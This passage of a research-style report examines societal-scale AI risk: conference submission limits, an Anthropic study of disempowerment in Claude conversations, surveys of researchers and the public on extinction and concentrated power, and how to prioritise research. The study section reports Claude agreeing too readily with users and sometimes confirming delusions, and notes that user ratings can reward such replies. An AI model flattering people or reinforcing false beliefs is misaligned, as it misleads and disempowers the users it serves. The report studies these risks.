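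A conference can reject a correct and important proof that its authors do not understand without losing the result, because the proof is already public by the time the committee meets. The authors lose the conference's endorsement, which now depends partly on whether they understand their own work, something a correct proof used to be reasonable evidence of.

It is too early to tell whether the changes have worked. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new limits, and received more than 1,600 even with them. Its 99 members have about 17 papers each, though outside reviewers help. The cap affects some people, since at least one author appears on exactly five papers, but nobody knows how many submissions there would have been without it. The committee will announce its decisions in February 2027, and the June conference will show whether the speakers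 can answer questions.

ICLR, a machine learning conference, has chosen a blunter limit. It allows established authors 20 papers but anyone new to the field only one, according to its blog. That rule treats a promising doctoral student the same as someone who generates papers in bulk. STOC requires more of each author but allows newcomers five papers, the same as everyone else.

STOC is a good example of an institution adapting before it fails. It could adapt within a year partly because a small group of specialists had the authority to decide who may submit and how. Courts have less freedom. A judge can punish someone for inventing a citation, but a court can't cap the number of lawsuits it accepts each year.

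### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) is the first large-scale analysis of real chatbot use to look for signs of people losing control of their own beliefs and choices. It describes people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask an AI to draft a letter to the council about a plan to clear it, then send the letter even though it does not reflect their view.

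The researchers do not count losing a skill as disempowerment by itself. For example, they do not consider a driver disempowered for relying on GPS and no longer being able to navigate by the stars. But Hartzog and Silbey treat lost expertise as a harm in its own right, so a low rate of disempowerment in this study would not address their concern.

The study covered 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small AI model removed purely technical conversations and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe", so that no researcher had to read anyone's conversation. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" would count as close enough whether the human had chosen "mild" or "severe".

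Transcripts seldom reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

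In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might hand over decisions in many parts of life. In the conversations with distorted beliefs, Claude rarely made up facts and more often agreed too readily with what the user already thought. Users usually asked for this agreement, with questions such as "am I wrong?" Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

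Signs of actual harm were rarer. About 0.048% of all conversations contained evidence that someone had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% contained evidence that someone had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The first group was roughly one in ten of the conversations with at least moderate potential for distorted beliefs, and the second was roughly one in fifty of those with at least moderate potential for distorted actions. Both percentages are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always return to the chat to say so.

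At 100 million conversations a day, even the low rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs would mean about 76,000 conversations daily. The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, and found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not say why, but users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

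Those ratings also show the incentive in Oberman's model, in which an adviser gains approval by making people rely on it. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed above it when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. A company that trained its model directly on such ratings could therefore reward disempowering replies. The researchers also took a model used in training to score replies and had it score Claude's answers to 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not make disempowering replies much more or less common, so the incentive in users' ratings did not carry over strongly to this scoring model.

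Anthropic was studying its own product, with one of its own models doing the rating, and had an obvious reason to prefer low numbers. But two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, so they had less reason to play the problem down. The team published its rating instructions so that other companies could repeat the study on their own chatbots. Outsiders can't check the original result, though, because the conversations are private.

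### What the records leave out

Clumsy operations are the most likely to be recorded, and a well-hidden one would not be recorded at all, so known cases probably make manipulation look cruder than it is. The New Hampshire call imitated one of the most famous voices in the world, and Grok talked about South Africa to people who had asked about baseball.

Records of failure also omit the cases that went well. Charlotin's list leaves out a tenant whose chatbot cited the right decisions and who avoided eviction. Without a count of such people, the list can't show whether chatbots help or harm people without a lawyer.

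Slow harms are the hardest to record. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reports from a public database for 13 kinds of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. It rates one incident at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over many events, and MIT gives the displacement of workers as an example. If AI did cause part of the shortfall in jobs for young Americans, most of it would never appear as an incident, because nobody would report an employer's decision not to advertise a job. Reporting is also voluntary, so a rise in recorded incidents may only mean that more people are reporting them.

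Random sampling would fill some of these gaps. A court could check every citation in a few hundred randomly chosen filings a year. It could also check some filings from before ChatGPT, since Charlotin's list leaves out fake citations that had nothing to do with AI. These checks would show how many errors go unnoticed and whether they have become more common. Detecting slow harms requires measuring the same organisation repeatedly, for example by testing every year whether a newspaper's reporters can still check a story without AI.

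## What researchers, specialists and the public say in surveys

Survey results about AI vary widely with who is asked and how the question is worded. When AI researchers described their greatest worry in their own words, 3.9% mentioned concentrated power, whereas 55% of European policy specialists chose it when picking up to three risks from a list. Because the two questions measured different things, these percentages do not show how much the groups differ in their concern.

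### What worries AI researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) analyses 4,260 survey responses from people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. The team, at University College London, thinks this is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. About three-quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

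The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people answered. Coders sorted the answers into about 50 categories, sometimes putting one answer into two or three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control came to 4.0%, power concentration to 3.9% and existential risk to 3.4%.

The figure for existential risk is low partly because the coders counted it separately from alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment. These five categories add up to 12%, more than any single category, although the true share is lower if some answers fell into more than one of them. Power concentration, inequality, the profit motive and technology companies add up to 13%, with the same caveat. Karanam acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential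 threat of AI?* that the coders' subjective judgement shaped the categories.

The question also measured which risk researchers prioritised, not how likely they thought each risk was. A researcher who thought AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction might still name misinformation, because it is already happening or seems easier to address. The 97% who named something other than existential risk did not necessarily dismiss it.

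O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. Other answers in the survey make this less clear. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed, though the survey did not define the term. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%).

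The team emailed 99,516 researchers, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 (about 5.3%) completed it. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply, but it's hard to say which worries this would have inflated.

The answers are also old, since researchers gave them in June and July 2024, before AI agents could complete a day's programming or solve famous problems in mathematics. Experts' expectations can go out of date much sooner. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. Researchers might now worry more about jobs or about losing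 control of AI, but the 2024 answers can't show whether they do.

### How likely researchers think extinction is

The best-known estimate of existential risk comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. Depending on the question's wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) also cites this range.

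This is compatible with the London result. The 5% is the probability a typical researcher gave, while the 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their main worry. Both figures would be accurate if nearly all researchers thought extinction was possible but unlikely and worried more about something else.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' objections to the 2023 survey's wording, sample and funding. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. The second criticism doesn't apply to the 5% figure, because that question didn't include the assumption.

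Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, did take part but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. This is a more serious problem for the 5% figure, because the median combines answers from people who may have imagined different scenarios, such as a rogue superintelligence or a slow loss of human influence over the economy. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the sample left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

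AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major existential threat. Grace replied to critics that at least one survey should ask whether researchers think this threat is real, and that people at AI Impacts hold more varied views than the critics assume. The funding is a reason to examine the survey questions closely, but it does not show that the results are wrong.

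The survey itself contains better evidence that wording matters. Respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and the same chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. A machine that did every task better than people could presumably do every job, so these dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. If two descriptions of nearly the same event produce such different forecasts, a single figure for the chance of extinction is unlikely to be stable either.

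AI Impacts appears not to have repeated its survey since 2023. By January 2026 it had published only a reanalysis of the 2023 answers and a guide to its methods. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), which put the same question to 241 language models, still used the 2023 answers as its comparison. The models' answers may help show what chatbots tell their users, but they are poor evidence about the risk, because the models learned from what people had already written about it.

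*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could support that policy because they worry about jobs or cyberattacks, without expecting extinction.

### Leaders in existential-risk work

People who work on existential risk give higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders and key thinkers in the field surveyed attendees in advance and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

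Respondents disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. The median therefore covers outcomes that some respondents would call catastrophic and others would not.

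The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems. Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73%) wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. The average answer was +0.78 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), compared with −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected this later leaned towards less.

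Respondents could also choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. People who wrote memos for the summit broadly agreed that the field was shorter of talent than of money.

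These answers are about where extra effort should go, given how much each problem already gets. A respondent could believe misalignment is the greatest danger but think enough people already work on it, so the −0.14 does not mean that these leaders consider misalignment less dangerous than a human takeover.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, objected that the organisers had favoured this result by inviting people partly for their shared views and by recommending memos by prominent figures that argued for more work on human takeovers. Kulveit guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Kulveit also found the question about resources confusing, because some people may have voted for more of everything while others assumed a fixed total.

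The organisers accepted that they had selected people concerned about existential risk, and thought this was fair for such an event. But they thought Kulveit overstated the influence of the reading. They had highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and memos about the risks of aligned AI ranked well. They also thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though they lacked complete data on this.

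The votes show that the memos were popular with attendees, but they don't resolve the objection about who attended. The organisers could test whether the reading list affected answers by comparing those given before and after they published it. Even if it had no effect, the 73% figure would apply to one community, not to AI researchers in general.

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard in which the audience's median estimate of the risk was about 50% before the event began. AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a closely similar question. Small changes in wording and two years of progress in AI may explain some of the difference, but people who go to a talk on existential risk are also more likely to be worried about it.

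### Why concern about concentrated power ranges from 4% to 73%

Two studies of specialists used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can usually revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European specialists in mid-2024, 22 of whom answered the first round. The second study was designed to bring out disagreement rather than settle it.

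| Who answered | What they had to do | Result for concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (O’Donovan and colleagues) | Name one worry in their own words | 3.9% named it |
| AI risk experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Choose three worries from a list of 24 | 23.5% chose it |
| European policy specialists (Ojanen and colleagues) | Choose up to three risks to democratic societies from a list of eight | 54.5% chose it |
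| Leaders in existential-risk work | Say whether AI-enabled human takeover needs more resources | 73% said it did |

Much of the range comes from how the questions were asked. Someone picking three items at random would choose any given one 12.5% of the time from a list of 24, and 37.5% of the time from a list of eight. The experts, who had the longer list, chose concentrated power nearly twice as often as chance would predict, and the European specialists chose it about one and a half times as often. By this measure the experts were at least as concerned as the specialists, although their percentage was less than half as high. A list also reminds people of risks they might not have thought of.

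The European percentage also represents only 12 of 22 specialists, so one changed answer would move it by 4.5 points. Only two of the 22 worked in industry. The question was about democratic societies, which naturally brings power to mind. Ten specialists chose disinformation, seven chose the erosion of citizens' knowledge, and seven chose unemployment and inequality.

In the larger study, 22.1% of the experts chose disinformation and 21.6% chose "loss of consensus reality", meaning that people no longer share a common set of facts. Only weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) ranked above concentrated power. People in national security have different priorities. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, an American survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, and automated disinformation came second.

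Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts how likely concentrated power was to cause a catastrophe within five years. The experts estimated an 18% chance if governments and companies took no further precautions, and 11% if they took practical, cost-effective ones. "Catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. These outcomes are far from equivalent, since a financial crisis could easily cause over $100 billion in losses without democracy collapsing.

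The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, which may have raised the estimates, since people often specialise in what worries them. Saeri and colleagues add that experts tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The 18% is therefore stronger evidence of specialists' concern about concentrated power than of the probability of such a catastrophe.

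### What the public thinks

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and concerned about jobs.

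The public also worries about extreme outcomes. About two-thirds of respondents to a September poll saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But "moderate" has no fixed meaning, so the result can't be compared with the researchers' 5%.

In the October poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so the poll doesn't show what they would give up to achieve any of them.

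The same problem affects the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), in which 86% supported a guaranteed off switch for AI. The institute is an advocacy group, and an off switch sounds attractive if nobody mentions its possible drawbacks. A better test would have people choose between, for example, slower AI with stronger job protection and faster AI with cheaper services.

### What surveys can measure about institutions

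Surveys are most useful for measuring legitimacy. In the October poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either major party had an advantage on the issue. This is a reason to worry about public confidence in politicians, but it doesn't mean that elections have lost legitimacy, since people can dislike how a president handles AI and still accept that the president won.

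To find out whether AI is making people less willing to accept institutions' decisions, pollsters could ask people whether they would accept an election result after both sides had used AI to persuade voters, and whether they would accept a court ruling that a judge had drafted with AI. Pollsters would need to repeat these questions for years, with the same wording, in places that use AI to different degrees, which none of these polls does.

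Surveys are worse at detecting losses that people aren't aware of. For example, many of the causal inference specialists who followed an AI agent's choices would probably have said in a survey that they were in control. Someone who has adopted a false belief from a chatbot may report being well informed.

Surveys about a court's work can be more informative if they include the people who do it. Well before any effect appears in the number of cases decided, a judge may notice that junior lawyers can no longer explain their own arguments. AI researchers know what a model can do, but most have no special knowledge of how a courtroom or a newsroom works. Their estimates of harm to institutions would be easier to interpret alongside answers from judges, editors and election officials about specific changes they had seen.

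## Is "societal-scale risk" a useful way to frame the problem?

How people describe the danger of AI may affect what governments do about it, just as the wording of a survey question affects the answers. The phrase "societal-scale risk" covers lost jobs, manipulated elections and human extinction. Some critics think this breadth draws attention away from the people AI is already harming. Others think claims this broad are untestable, or that governments will use them to justify taking more control.

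### Attention to present harms

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Their objection assumes that people who hear more about extinction will care less about harms such as biased hiring software.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups only in content.

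The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance after adjusting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, where people also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

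These results are good evidence of what readers think after seeing a few headlines. But survey respondents can rate every risk highly, whereas legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the experiments don't show how talk of existential risk affects funding and regulation.

The evidence on funders and legislators is weaker. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes how concern about existential risk led to a British summit, a Californian safety bill and more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI. This doesn't show that the money or time would otherwise have gone to present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, partly because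 AI ethics organisations kept getting funding while talk of extinction increased. But that evidence dates from 2023, and ethics funding might have grown faster without competition from existential risk concerns.

*Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by AI committees in US states with research on how people interact with computers. Misinformation came up in 44% of the committee reports. None of them addressed AI pursuing its own goals, a subject that 48% of the research papers covered. These committees, at least, do not seem to have been preoccupied with rogue AI. A better test would be whether foundations that began funding work on catastrophic risk then gave less for present harms, compared with similar foundations.

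### AI as "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a different part of the frame. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

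Their main argument rests on the difference between what AI can do and how widely people use it. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and organisations then have to change how they work. The last stage, diffusion, is usually the slowest. Factories took nearly 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners first had to redesign them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow diffusion further. For example, one tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

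If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions have decades to adapt. They still list concentrated power, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding among AI's risks, and consider these far more important than catastrophic misalignment if AI is a normal technology. But they think such harms are unlikely to be existential, and they reject the remedies motivated by fear of superintelligence.

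Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred remedy is resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. To counter phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords, they would rely more on email filters and staff training than on teaching AI models to refuse, because a model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a thief. They also want more technical expertise in government and legal protection for whistleblowers, which would help however AI develops. They admit that another of their proposals, promoting openly available models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

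In a 2026 response, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly but thought its dangers were unlike those of earlier technologies, partly because new abilities can surprise even its developers. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They acknowledged that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They still preferred strengthening defences there to restricting what AI companies can release.

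An important limit on the argument from slow diffusion is that AI can disrupt institutions that haven't adopted it. A swarm of AI personas could disrupt an election even if the electoral commission used no AI, and authors could use AI to write more papers for the STOC conference before it had adapted. The argument works better for changes that organisations make themselves, and it fits the Danish finding that chatbots had hardly affected pay or hours by the end of 2024.

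In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They describe institutions as a source of stability that also needs "serious reforms", and call resilience the most neglected defence. They still disagree with people who worry about institutions, mostly about how much time there is.

### What would count against a claim of institutional harm

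*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises "sweeping visions" of technology completely transforming society. Claims of societal harm can be just as sweeping, and they predict nothing if they fit opposite results. For example, someone could say that AI is causing mistakes if a newspaper publishes more corrections after adopting it, or that staff no longer notice the mistakes if it publishes fewer.

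A testable claim names an institution, what it will lose, what to compare it with (Perlman's question) and by when. Some of the broad claims about AI could become testable in this way:

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI makes newspapers worse at correcting mistakes | Over five years, newspapers that use AI heavily correct as large a share of their mistakes as those that use it little |
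| Governments neglect citizens whose work they no longer tax | Countries that come to rely on taxing capital spend as much on schools and health as similar countries that don't |
| Offices become unable to manage without AI | Staff who switch it off for a week each year keep up with urgent work |
| AI personas create a false consensus | People who see a simulated swarm change their views no more than people who don't |

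To test the newspaper claim, independent checkers could find 400 mistakes in articles from each group of newspapers, then see how many the papers had corrected. If both groups had corrected about 40%, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly seven percentage points. That result would be evidence against a ten-point decline but could not rule out a five-point one.

In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true level might be zero and research could find out. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. They put catastrophic misalignment in this category. Damage to newspapers or courts is easier to investigate because people can look for its early stages now, but no such investigation can settle whether a loss would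 be permanent.

Waiting for conclusive evidence also has dangers. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that demands for more evidence helped to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They want governments to begin with rules that make AI's risks easier to study. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who treats an untested claim as false, but it justifies collecting evidence more readily than it justifies an expensive ban.

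### Who causes the harm and who suffers it

Saying that AI threatens "society" leaves out who built the system, who chose to use it and who was harmed by the mistake. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) accuses the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic of talking about an existential threat as though they were passive witnesses to it. Vague words for smaller harms cause a similar problem. Karanam found that AI researchers often cited "misuse" as a concern without specifying who would misuse what.

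People who study structural risk can reply that some harms have many causes, and that blaming one company would leave the others free to carry on. But each party is still responsible for its part in a shared harm. If software wrongly stops thousands of people's benefits, the supplier, the minister who bought it and the managers who removed the appeals staff each made a decision. Anyone describing the harm should name them, the claimants who went without money, and those who could change the rules that encouraged those decisions.

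Calling a risk "societal" can also present the worries of rich countries as if everyone shared them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy countries of trying to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It also argues that focusing on immediate harms does not adequately capture what AI could do to poorer countries.

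*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers 35 speeches and statements about AI from ten African countries and the African Union, and the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the Union. Every strategy strongly emphasised economic development, while six of the 13 countries' strategies gave safety little prominence. When governments discussed risks, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and said little about concentrated power or the erosion of democracy.

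Iluobe and Selvan argue that even a government short of money for hospitals and electricity should not leave AI safety until later, because countries are already choosing infrastructure and standards that will be hard to replace. Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Other countries may therefore write the rules for systems that Africans use, and safety tests designed elsewhere do not reliably work in African conditions.

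The study shows that governments' priorities differ, but it does not show that African officials would choose this frame. Iluobe and Selvan took their idea of structural risk largely from existing research on AI safety and governance. Their categories affect the result. Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms, which sounds much like concern about concentrated power in different words. Speeches and strategies are also imperfect guides to what governments do. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, scored medium to high on safety, while its leaders' public statements scored low.

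Dependence on foreign companies may be a more urgent threat in Kenya than in the United States, where many of those companies are based. Treating both countries as "society" would hide this difference, so anyone who uses the term "societal-scale risk" has to say which society they mean.

### Whether alarm does its own damage

Warnings about AI could make people distrust institutions that still work. O'Donovan and colleagues suggest that current talk about AI may be alienating the public and discouraging people from taking part in decisions, but their survey did not test this. An experiment could show some voters a warning about AI manipulation before an election, then ask whether they accepted the result.

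Alarm may also be a poor way to win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They found that people became more concerned when messages dealt with harms closer to their own lives, such as lost jobs and poor mental health.

A more serious worry is that governments will use the danger to justify lasting control. Kapoor and Narayanan argue, in their Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Thompson, that a government could keep powerful AI out of most people's hands only by licensing models and restricting open ones. The government would have to keep tightening the rules because developers can copy techniques and catch up within months. They cite the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a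 programmer. Courts and officials eventually lifted those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Concentrated power is itself a societal-scale risk, so people who use the frame have good reason to count it against any remedy that would increase it. They can also support measures that need no central control, such as better defences for hospitals. Some conflict remains, because if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, limiting who can build one might justify some concentration of power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that defending against a superintelligence and defending against powerful people call for opposite approaches.

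### What a list of separate harms leaves out

The "societal-scale risk" frame adds little for many harms. Legislators can ban deepfake pornography, for example, without a theory of how institutions fail. The frame is more useful when harms interact, build up or become hard to reverse.

Suppose journalists, auditors and courts each catch 90% of a government's serious mistakes, independently of one another. Only one mistake in 1,000 gets past all three. If AI weakens each check so that it catches 70%, 27 in 1,000 get through. A list of separate harms would show three checks that each miss three times as many mistakes, but the public would face 27 times as many uncorrected ones. If all three came to rely on the same AI model and missed the same mistakes, 300 in 1,000 would get through. Nobody has measured how closely real institutions' failures are linked, so this example only illustrates why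 the links matter.

Harm can also build up through changes that each look reasonable. If an office hands 5% of its remaining decisions to software every year, it will have handed over about 40% after ten years. A reviewer who considered only the latest change each year might approve all ten without anyone deciding whether software should make 40% of the office's decisions.

Whether people can reverse a harm affects how much they should spend to avoid it. A court can easily give up bad software only while its staff can still work without it, so it may be worth paying some of them to keep doing the work themselves, even if the software currently works well. The same reasoning applies to remedies, since an agency with power over every new AI model could outlast the danger that justified it, while a platform can switch off a filter that flags the wrong posts.

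## How views of risk bear on the choice of research agenda

For someone who thinks AI could do lasting damage to institutions, the decision to work on that problem also depends on whether enough people are already working on it, whether anyone knows how to reduce it, and whether they would be much better at something else. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* sets out a common way to weigh these considerations.

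### From a serious risk to a reason to work on it

The method compares problems by scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is how much harm a problem is likely to do. Solvability, also called tractability, is how much of that harm extra work could prevent. Neglectedness is how little work the problem already receives compared with its importance.

80,000 Hours scores problems by multiplying their scale, neglectedness and solvability, so a huge risk scores badly if nobody can reduce it. If each factor varied a hundredfold between problems, the total scores could vary a millionfold. Real differences are smaller, because large and neglected problems tend to be harder to solve. The scores are also rough guesses, so the top problem's score is probably too high.

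How large a problem is depends partly on values. Someone who cares about justice for its own sake would already consider ten years of corrupt courts in one country a large problem, while someone who cares mainly about extinction and permanent loss would consider it a small one unless it made a worse outcome more likely.

A ranking of problems also doesn't settle what a particular person should do, because people's skills differ. 80,000 Hours would rather see someone take an excellent opportunity on a less pressing problem than a mediocre one on the most pressing. For example, it says a great economist should probably look for a way to apply economics instead of retraining as a biologist.

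### A worked example

80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, where "control" means safeguards that prevent disaster even if a system is misaligned. It estimates that tens of people work on each of many other AI risks, including concentrated power. There is no good count of the people working on the risk that AI damages institutions, so suppose there are 50.

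Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the number of people achieves the same amount. The value of one more person is then proportional to

scale × solvability / number of people already working on the problem

If the two problems were equally large and equally solvable, one more person would achieve 1,000/50 = 20 times as much on institutional risk as on alignment. But Davidson guessed that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If institutional risk is a tenth as large, the advantage falls to twofold, and if progress on it is also half as easy, the advantage disappears.

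The table starts from the twofold advantage and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of one more person on institutional risk, relative to alignment |
|---|---|
| Starting point: 50 people, a risk ten times smaller, equally solvable | 2 |
| The risk is only three times smaller | 6.7 |
| Progress is half as easy | 1 |
| 200 people work on institutional risk, not 50 | 0.5 |
| 250 of the 1,000 already work mainly on institutions | 0.25 |
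| The value of an extra person falls with the square root of headcount | 0.45 |
| This researcher is three times as good at institutional work | 6 |

The headcounts are less reliable than they look. The figure of 1,000 is based on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which estimates that there are about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 non-technical staff. Some of the non-technical staff work on policy, so they may already be dealing with institutions. McAleese estimates that the total was only 400 in 2022. A field of 50 could grow just as fast, and a student who spent three years preparing to join it might find it less neglected by then.

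It is also unclear whom to count, because judges, election officials and editors protect institutions every day without calling it AI safety. For example, the committee that changed the rules for the STOC conference was dealing with a flood of AI-assisted papers as part of its ordinary work. If such people will solve most of the problem anyway, a specialist adds less than we would expect from the figure of 50.

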